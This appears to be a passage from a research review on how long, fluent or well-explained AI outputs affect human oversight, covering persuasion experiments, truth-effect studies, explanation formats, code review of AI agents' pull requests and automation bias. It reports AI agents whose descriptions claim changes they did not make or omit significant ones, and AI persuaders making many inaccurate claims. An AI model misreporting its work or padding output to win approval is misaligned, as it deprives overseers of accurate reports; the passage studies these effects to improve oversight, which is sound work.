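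Trusting longer answers would be sensible if they were better, and *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they are. It tested 13 models on 413 questions about American law. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, a reference answer for each, and a list of everything a correct answer had to contain. A model's answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and its sources checked out.

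The lawyers' reference answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most, about 2,320 words per answer, and GPT-5.4-mini the least, about 350. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between length and accuracy was about 0.7, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. GPT-5.4-mini was also the least accurate model, at 12.6%.

But GPT-5.5 was correct on 40% of questions with about 990 words, while Sonnet 4.6 was correct on 38.5% with more than twice as many. Drozdov and colleagues think length reflects a model's ability rather than producing it. In a sample of answers they read, much of the extra length came from headings, uncontested points of law and background the question didn't require. The scoring may also have favoured long answers, since the average question had more than nine requirements and an answer that covers more points is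 less likely to miss one.

Even if more accurate models generally write more, the longer of two answers from the same model isn't necessarily more likely to be right. An invented example shows why. In it, each model writes equal numbers of shorter and longer answers.

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers | All answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 300 words, 25% right | 700 words, 15% right | 500 words, 20% right |
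| Model B | 1,600 words, 45% right | 2,400 words, 35% right | 2,000 words, 40% right |

Model B writes more than model A and is right twice as often, so length goes with accuracy across the two models. Within each model, though, the longer answers are worse. This could easily happen if hard questions call for more explanation and also produce more mistakes. With equal numbers of answers from each model, the overall relation is the sum of two parts:

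Cov(length, correct) = Cov(model's average length, model's accuracy) + average within-model Cov(length, correct).

Covariance is positive when longer answers tend to be right and negative when they tend to be wrong. In the example, the covariance is +75 between models and −15 within models, for a total of +60. An overseer who always uses model B needs the within-model figure, and the total would mislead them. The total could be useful to someone who receives text from unknown models, because length would hint at which model wrote it. But that hint can easily become unreliable, since anyone can ask a weak model for a longer answer, and raters' length bias can make a model's answers longer without making them better.

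In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of right and wrong answers to radiology questions. They gave 169 multiple-choice questions to 34 models, first without help and then with a report summarising relevant medical evidence. They measured length in tokens, the pieces of words that models process.

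| | Median length, correct answers | Median length, incorrect answers | Average share of models correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the evidence report | 280 tokens | 256 tokens | 74% |
| With the evidence report | 660 tokens | 668 tokens | 81% |

Without the report, correct answers were slightly longer than incorrect ones. The difference was statistically significant but too small to be useful. A randomly chosen correct answer would be longer than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the report, length predicted correctness no better than guessing.

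With the report, the models wrote answers that were more than twice as long and more often correct, presumably because it gave them more to write about and better information. But among answers written under the same conditions, length was almost unrelated to correctness, so here too a comparison between groups would have been misleading.

However, Farajiamiri and colleagues combined the answers of all 34 models, so differences between models could hide a relation within individual ones. Length is also less likely to matter in multiple-choice questions than in a legal memo, because a one-letter answer can be completely correct. Still, their results give an overseer no reason to trust a long answer more than a short one, and nobody in these studies has shown that length is a good guide to accuracy within a single model.

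### Persuasion by number of claims

The largest experiments on why long answers influence people concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with a language model instructed to change their view on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values.

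The most effective strategy was telling the model to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led the model to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, so other differences between the strategies may also have affected persuasion.

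The claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the averages across all combinations were 5.6 claims and 16%. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and a person checking the text would have to find all of them.

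The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, not the source of the persuasion. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, when the total number of claims was held constant, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion.

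A later set of experiments limited how much an AI could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for the issues and could win cash prizes. In one experiment, the debaters had also spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. A third group of participants talked to an AI that was limited to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed.

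| | Words per reply | Delay before reply | Claims per conversation | Shift in opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | 9.7 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | about 9.7 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | about 13.8 points |

The restriction removed the AI's whole advantage. The researchers randomly assigned people to each version, so this is the best evidence that an AI gains influence by writing more. But the restriction also slowed the AI down and cut the number of claims it made by two-thirds, so the number of words may not be the only cause. When the researchers analyzed both together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Confident language did not explain the advantage, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders,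 though it also hedged less.

These figures also show that the term "information density" is misleading. Multiplying words per reply by the average number of replies suggests that the restricted AI made a claim about every 30 words, and the unrestricted AI one about every 50. The restricted AI was denser but less persuasive, so influence was associated with the total number of claims rather than their density. The total doesn't fully explain influence either, since the coached debaters did as well as the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims.

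Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The third is the shortcut that Petty and Cacioppo found in their uninvolved students, and it would be a clear case of unearned authority. The first two could be reasonable responses to evidence if the claims were true.

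Participants were poor at telling whether a persuader's claims were accurate. The share of claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. Because a false claim adds about as much confidence as a true one, even someone who weighs each claim carefully can end up more confident than the evidence justifies.

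The effect could be weaker for overseers. Nobody asked these participants to look for mistakes, and policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong as a citation can. Much of the persuasion also depended on conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single 200-word message from an AI moved opinion by about seven points, well short of what the same models achieved in conversation. Knowing the issue seems to protect people a little, since in the 2026 experiments the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

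The AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for oversight than for politics, because an overseer who is only briefly persuaded can still approve a report that stays in use for years.

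## Fluent prose and plausible explanations

People tend to believe a statement slightly more when it is easy to read, although some of the research on this is shaky. Padding can make text harder to read, so an AI system's verbosity may weaken the effect of its fluency. Explanations raise a different problem because they also give an overseer reasons to accept an answer. Those reasons help an overseer who can check them, but a model can also produce plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

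### Well-written text and easy reading

Fluent prose doesn't always produce processing fluency, the reader's feeling of ease. An insurance contract can be grammatical, well organised and exhausting to read. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that explanations from language models scored as more complex and harder to read than explanations from people. Readability scores usually depend on the length of words and sentences, so they only approximate how easy a text feels to read, but the result still suggests that polished AI text can be hard to read. Verbosity is separate from both polish and ease of reading, since a short, dense answer can be harder to read than a long, padded one.

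Polished prose can also make readers think its author is capable. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers guessed whether a person, a language model or both had written a research abstract. Of 33 guesses about abstracts written by a model alone, only 3 were correct. One reader attributed such an abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem".

### Mistaking ease for truth or understanding

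Psychologists isolate the feeling of ease by changing how a sentence looks but not its words. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 undergraduates judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that stood out clearly, such as blue and red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. The colours were not evidence about geography, so any extra belief they produced was unearned. Participants judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

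The effect was also small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has a larger effect of 0.49 standard deviations, according to a meta-analysis of 70 studies (Dechêne et al., 2010). If a wordy report makes the same claim in its summary, body and conclusion, the repetition may therefore increase readers' belief more than the clear layout does.

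People seem to learn this habit from experience. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that they rely on ease because statements that are easy to process have usually turned out to be true. In one of its experiments, participants believed easy statements less after a learning phase in which those statements tended to be false. An overseer might likewise learn to trust fluent AI text less, but only after repeatedly finding errors in it.

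Contrast may matter too. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a hypothesis that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easier to read than the ones before it. If so, an overseer who reads only smooth AI text should respond less to its smoothness than one who reads it among clumsy human drafts.

Fluency can make people overestimate how well they understand something, as well as how likely it is to be true. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning* describes an experiment with two recordings of a 31-minute lecture by the same instructor, who gestured, varied their voice, moved around and paused in the right places in one recording and read from notes in the other. Students who saw the polished version were more confident that they had learned the material, but they did not learn more. An overseer could likewise finish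 a well-written report feeling that they had followed the argument, but be unable to say where it might be wrong.

Some well-known findings about ease of reading have not held up. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled an experiment in which a hard-to-read font seemed to help people solve tricky maths problems with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found no effect. The experiment tested careful thinking, not belief, so this result doesn't refute Reber and Schwarz. But it is a reason for caution about small studies that change a font or a colour and report a striking result.

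There is little direct evidence on AI text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* reports an experiment with 81 people. Readers who received no added signals about a text's origins gave fluent falsehoods an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. These readers struggled to tell the two apart, but they might have struggled just as much with the same falsehoods in clumsy prose, so the comparison doesn't show that fluency misled them.

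### Long words that made authors look less intelligent

Complicated language would give writers authority if readers took it as a sign of expertise, and many writers seem to count on this. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

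Oppenheimer then tested whether the strategy works. In the first of five experiments, students read an extract from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, while others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus, if there was one. The long words made readers less willing to admit the applicant.

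This could have happened because the thesaurus substitutions were poor word choices. Oppenheimer therefore also replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with short synonyms. Readers rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent, which suggests that the long words were the problem.

The table gives the average ratings. The first row shows willingness to admit the applicant, on a scale from −7 to 7, and the others show the author's perceived intelligence, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large, in either direction, if the change had no effect, calculated from Oppenheimer's test statistics.

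| What made the text harder to read | People | Easier version | Harder version | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest synonyms | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes, with the author named | 39 in total | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.06 for both rows |
| The same translation, with the author anonymous | | 4.7 | 4.0 | |
| Original long words instead of short ones | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
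| A hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

The faint printout reversed the effect. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could see why the page was hard to read, knew that it wasn't the author's fault, and overcorrected. Readers who can identify an irrelevant influence may therefore resist it, but they may also overcorrect.

All the results went in the direction Oppenheimer predicted, but most are statistically weak. Only the toner result has a p-value clearly below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from 27 people. Oppenheimer also cautions that Stanford students may be unusually able to see past difficult vocabulary, and that experts may find their own field's jargon easy. A doctor reads "myocardial infarction" without effort and might trust a letter less if it avoided such terms.

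Oppenheimer mostly made words longer, not texts longer, so the experiments don't test verbosity directly. But surplus words can also tire a reader, which gives padding two possible effects on belief:

total effect of padding = direct effect + (change in ease × effect of ease).

Suppose that 100 extra words raise acceptance of an answer by six points because it looks thorough, but also lower its ease of reading by one point on a seven-point scale. If each point of lost ease reduces acceptance by four points, the net gain is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If the extra words lowered ease by two points, acceptance would instead fall by two points overall.

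This could help explain why people believed longer explanations more in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, while 21 extra words of personal references made a neutral assistant less persuasive in the study by Yazan and colleagues. The explanation isn't certain for either result, because the comparisons differed in other ways too. But fluency and verbosity are separate causes, and a remedy for one could strengthen the other. For example, training a model to stop padding its answers would make them easier to read and perhaps more believable.

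### Explanations for right and wrong answers

An explanation can persuade because it reads well or because it contains good reasons. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested which kinds of explanation help people who can't easily solve a problem themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for engineering colleges in India.

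Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Half of the answers were right. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned an extra $0.25 for every correct judgement.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

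- Answer only.
- Reasoning trace: the answer and the full text R1 produced while working on the problem.
- Summary: the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words, similar to what several AI companies show their users.
- One-sided explanation: the answer and up to 250 words in which another model argued that it was right, whether or not it was.
- Two-sided explanation: the answer, up to 250 words on why it might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

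Their main measure, "false trust", is the share of the answers a person judged correct that were actually wrong. It differs from the false acceptance rate F, which is the share of wrong answers that the person accepted. When half the answers are wrong, as here, the two are related by

false trust = F / (F + H),

where H is the share of right answers accepted. With two-sided explanations, for example, false trust was 46.9 / (46.9 + 67.7), or about 41%. The last two columns of the table convert the results into the measures of discrimination and response bias used earlier.

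| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
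| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. People who saw reasoning traces accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong ones no more often. They distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as people who saw two-sided explanations. People who saw summaries also accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones.

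The case against one-sided explanations is stronger. People who saw them accepted more wrong answers than any other group, and their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times those of people who saw both sides (p = 0.017). But compared with showing only the answer, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by four. The explanations therefore carried some information about which answers were right, even though the model that wrote them was told to defend every answer.

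The main advantage of two-sided explanations over reasoning traces is that their readers leaned less towards saying yes, which is safer when a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection. Neither accuracy nor acceptance of wrong answers differed significantly between the two groups. The gain in accuracy over seeing only the answer is also uncertain. It was significant in a model that allowed for differences between people and problems (p = 0.032), but the range was −2.6 to +17 points in a simpler comparison.

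People accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, even though the two-sided explanations could be twice as long. So the content of the additional text can outweigh any effect of its length.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of reasoning traces. People accepted the most wrong answers with one-sided explanations, the format they most often said had helped them. A company that chose its explanation format by user ratings could easily pick that one.

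### Reassuring explanations of bad forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) examined a kind of explanation that had averaged more than four out of five for quality in earlier research. Their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. The results are therefore evidence about automated reviewers and only hint at how human reviewers might behave.

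A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use. Each explanation restated a numerical breakdown of one forecast in up to 200 words of prose. The judges then had to say which of four size ranges the forecast's error fell into. The researchers sometimes supplied an explanation from a different week, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence.

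| | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Matching explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation from another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. The matching explanations significantly raised confidence, and the rise from the mismatched ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Both rises were small, but an explanation of a different forecast should not have raised confidence at all.

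In another experiment, the explanations did more harm. The researchers altered the past consumption figures that the program relied on, so that consumption looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no explanation, but only 15% when they had one. Explanations also made them slightly better at recognising sound forecasts, correctly calling 98.3% of them reliable instead of 95.0%.

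If calling a forecast reliable counts as accepting it, d′ barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.08, while c fell from −1.08 to −1.58. The explanations had almost no effect on the judges' ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones, but made them more willing to approve both, even though the explanations accurately described how the program had used the false figures. An accurate account of how a system reached its conclusion can therefore reassure readers even when the conclusion is wrong.

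### When a reader can check the steps

Overseers would be wrong to ignore explanations altogether. A bad argument for an answer is a reason to doubt the answer, so a reader who can recognise bad arguments benefits from seeing them. Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(seems sound | answer right) / P(seems sound | answer wrong).

The same convincing explanation can be much stronger evidence for one overseer than for another. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a reader who can't follow the details finds 90% of explanations for right answers convincing, along with 75% of those for wrong answers. A convincing explanation should raise that reader's confidence in the answer only from 50% to about 55%. If a specialist is also convinced by 90% of the explanations for right answers, but by just 20% of those for wrong answers, a convincing explanation should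 raise the specialist's confidence to about 82%.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) shows that people can check solutions well when the steps are short and open to inspection. The researchers gave 50 participants solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, averaging about four steps, and planted a single error in some of them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and saw an error in only 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solution stated a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions, although more participants preferred this format than any other.

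These percentages come from small numbers of judgements, since each participant judged each format only once. Participants also saw the same problem solved in six formats, with some solutions free of errors, so they could compare them. An overseer with a single AI system usually has nothing to compare its answers with. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, professionals saw one analysis of each problem and often accepted conclusions that contradicted the reasoning just above them.

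Some errors are also harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable, together with the AI's reasoning. When the researchers had inserted a contradiction into the reasoning, 69% of participants reported an error, compared with 66% for an invented detail and only 39% for a missing step. Since 16% also reported an error in sound reasoning, some of that 39% may not have noticed the missing step. Participants who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

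Missing steps were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models, though some of those steps may have been too obvious to state. Missing steps are a particular problem in summaries, which leave steps out on purpose. An overseer who sees only a summary can't tell whether the model skipped a calculation or the summary left it out.

Palod and colleagues chose problems that most participants couldn't solve and designed the study to resemble a setting without outside help. Overseers at work have more options. A programmer can run the code, and a doctor can open the patient's record. Knowledge helped even within the study. When participants said that they knew how to solve a problem, they judged 80% of answers correctly without any explanation, but only 62% with arguments on both sides. These figures come from a fraction of the judgements, so the drop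 may be chance, but a plausible argument against a right answer could mislead even someone who knows how to solve the problem.

When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged the answer correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone and 59% with a reasoning trace. So the trace may have helped even people who couldn't check the solution. Perhaps they noticed when it kept backtracking or changing conclusions, which a tidy summary would have hidden.

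Working overseers have disadvantages too. Half the answers in the study were wrong and every judgement affected the participant's pay, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who approves hundreds of mostly correct outputs has less reason to read each explanation closely. An overseer working outside their field may also depend on the text nearly as much as the participants did. The official with the report on nurse shortages can check whether its recommendations follow from its figures, but not whether the figures are real, unless the report cites an accessible source and the official takes the time to read it.

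## Effects on the quality of review

Reviewers can miss errors in long AI text because it takes longer to read, whether or not they believe it. Wrong AI advice also leads professionals to worse decisions, though most trials can't show whether its wording was the cause. But people also ignore or dispute much of what AI writes, so polished answers aren't always reviewed leniently.

### What makes a good review

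A good review catches most errors, raises few false alarms, takes a reasonable amount of time and produces comments specific enough for the author to act on. In the terms used earlier, the share of errors caught is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, and the false alarm rate is 1 minus the hit rate.

Review times and comments are easier to measure than errors, because nobody has to establish which outputs were correct, but they are harder to interpret. A quick approval may mean that the work was clear and sound, or that the reviewer barely looked at it. The comment "this repeats a function we already have" shows that the reviewer compared the change with the rest of the program, while "looks good" shows very little. Most of the evidence from real workplaces consists of times and comments, so it can suggest that reviews got worse but seldom prove it.

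### Running out of time

Suppose a reviewer has five minutes for a report, reads 240 words a minute from the beginning, and notices 80% of the errors in the part they read. If errors are equally common throughout the report, then

share of errors caught = 0.8 × min(1, 240 × 5 / number of words),

where "min" keeps the share of the report read from exceeding 100%. The table applies this to two lengths from the legal benchmark described earlier: the average length of the lawyers' own answers and that of the wordiest model's.

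| | 536-word report | 2,320-word report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time needed to read all of it | 2.2 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Share read in five minutes | 100% | 52% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 41% |

The reviewer trusts the long report no more than the short one but catches about half as large a share of its errors. If each report contains two errors and the reviewer rejects a report on finding either, the chance of approval rises from 4% for the short report to about 34% for the long one. To skim the whole long report, the reviewer would have to read 464 words a minute, which would catch more errors only if the reviewer noticed more than 41% of them at that speed.

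This calculation covers only reading, and some errors can't be found by reading alone. An invented reference looks just like a real one until someone searches for it. Longer reports usually contain more claims to look up, so length could add more work than calculated. It could also add less, because an experienced reviewer may know which parts are most likely to be wrong and go straight to them.

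To separate the effects of overload and authority, researchers would have to vary report length and review time independently, plant errors in known places, and record which parts each reviewer read. If time is the only problem, reviewers should miss errors mainly in the unread half, and with ten minutes they should catch 80% again. Suppose that ten minutes raises the share they catch from 41% to only 65%. Lack of time would then explain 24 of the 39 percentage points lost, and authority or fatigue could explain the other 15. Reviewers' ratings of how likely each passage is to be correct would help distinguish between those two causes.

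Short texts offer a rough test of whether reviewers miss errors because they lack time to read. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, no output was longer than 150 words, which takes less than 40 seconds to read. The professionals still missed about two-thirds of the errors in the group of longest outputs, and lack of reading time is unlikely to be the reason.

### Reviewing code written by AI agents

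Software development leaves unusually good public records of review. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, someone who wants to change a program can submit a pull request, which contains the new code and a description of it. Reviewers comment on the request, then either merge the change into the program or reject it. Several studies have used AIDev, a dataset first described in 2025, to examine pull requests that AI agents submitted. These studies are observational, so the correlations they find don't establish causes.

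One concern is that agents write code that the program doesn't need, which is a programmer's version of verbosity. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for new functions that did the same job as existing ones. They gave each pull request a score,

redundancy = the largest value of cos(v(f), v(g)),

where f is any function the request adds, g is any function already in the program, and v turns a function into a list of numbers that represents what it does. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists are very similar. In 617 pull requests from one project, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Redundant code matters because a programmer who later fixes a bug in one copy may overlook the other. The comparison isn't perfect, though. The score depends on the single closest match, so a request that adds many functions has more chances to score highly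 than one that adds few.

Reviewers did not seem to mind repetition in agents' code. In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, comments on both agents' and people's work were mostly neutral in tone, and those on people's work expressed more anger and disgust. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents' code looks plausible enough that reviewers examine it less carefully. On this account, reviewers check whether the code works but not whether it repeats existing code.

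That would be unearned authority, but the study doesn't establish it. The redundancy scores came from one project and the comments from many, and the researchers did not compare how reviewers treated redundant and non-redundant changes. Reviewers may also see no point in getting angry with a program. The measurement of tone is uncertain too, because the software that classified emotions was trained on general English and may misread technical comments.

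The tone of review comments is a poor guide to approval. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Cursor's requests drew the highest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate.

| Agent | Style of description | Requests merged | Median time to a final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 83% | About 1 minute |
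| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists | 54% | 8.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many blocks of code | 43% | 13 hours |

Pull requests with more structured descriptions received faster responses and decisions. Clear organisation may have made the changes easier to understand, or it may have made reviewers less careful. Watanabe and colleagues also point out that the better-structured requests may have contained simpler changes or better code. Codex, the only agent that often used headings and lists, made smaller changes than the others, which alone might explain its faster reviews. Long descriptions don't appear to have won easy approval, since Claude Code and Copilot both wrote a lot and did worse than Codex. But a comparison of five agents can't separate the effect of their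 descriptions from that of their other differences.

A decision within a minute leaves little time for review. The person who merged the change may have asked the agent for it and tested it beforehand, or may have approved it without looking. Only about 22% of the pull requests received any comment from a human reviewer, but this is also hard to interpret, because someone may have tested a change without commenting on it.

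### When the description doesn't match the code

A reviewer who trusts a well-written description may not notice that the code does something else. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from the same five agents for such mismatches. A program checked whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. The program flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%.

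The researchers also classified 432 full and partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In another 22%, it left out significant changes, and in 19% it was generic or unfinished.

Reviewers accepted 28% of the flagged requests, compared with 80% of the others. Accepted flagged requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. These associations remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. If fluent descriptions reliably won approval for whatever came with them, the gap in acceptance should have been much smaller.

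Copilot accounts for much of the gap. It submitted 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and reviewers accepted 3.4% of those. Excluding Copilot's requests, reviewers accepted about 62% of flagged requests and 82% of the rest, which narrows the gap from 52 points to 20. The longer delay was statistically significant only for Codex. Copilot's flagged requests merged faster, though only eight were merged.

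Reviewers may also have rejected many flagged requests without detecting anything misleading. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and placeholder text, such as a note that the agent is starting work. An abandoned request of this kind is easy to reject. In a hand-checked sample, the program missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of the requests it flagged were not clear mismatches. The subtle mismatches that the program misses may also be the ones reviewers are most likely to miss, so the study could easily make reviewers look more careful than they are.

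### AI comments that programmers ignore

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,652 code review comments from four AI tools and from human reviewers working on the same projects. Human comments led to changes 60% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% for the AI tools.

Many of the AI comments were too vague to act on, but that explains only part of the difference. Among comments that made a specific suggestion and had a clear outcome, programmers acted on about 9% of those from the AI tools and 79% of those from people. This is strong evidence that people don't automatically defer to AI text. Many of the AI suggestions may have been wrong or trivial, so the gap doesn't necessarily show prejudice against AI. The tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which are far weaker than current ones.

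Concise comments were somewhat more likely to lead to changes, although the association was weak. When Sun and colleagues analysed the AI comments alone, length was not among the ten most useful predictors. The amount of code in a comment mattered more. Programmers acted on 23% of specific AI suggestions that were more than half code, but on 4% of those with no code. Ready-made code is easier to try than a paragraph of advice, so this preference may reflect the effort of checking as much as trust.

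Programmers also seem to tire of comments they didn't ask for. They acted on 12.8% of the most popular tool's specific suggestions when someone had requested the review, and on 6.8% when the review ran automatically. Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers reject a submission because an AI system has padded it, so these low rates are the closest evidence that wordy AI text can lose influence.

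### Professionals given wrong advice

Trials that deliberately give professionals wrong advice measure mistakes directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians the model's original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

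Physicians given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of roughly 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

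Training and freedom to ignore the AI did not fully protect the physicians in this trial from wrong advice. The trial doesn't show that the wrong advice made them do worse than they would have done alone, because every participant had access to some AI advice. Part of the 14-point difference may be help that the altered version failed to give. The trial also changed the content of the recommendations, not their length or fluency, so it can't show that presentation caused the deference.

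Radiologists have deferred to wrong advice that contained no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
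| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, so part of their deference was arguably earned. But each suggestion was only a category, so length and good writing can't explain the deference. The review calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes such deference more likely, but found no study of clinicians that had tested this directly. Trials of wrong advice therefore give a better estimate of how much damage deference can do than of how much fluency increases deference.

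### Whether expertise protects reviewers

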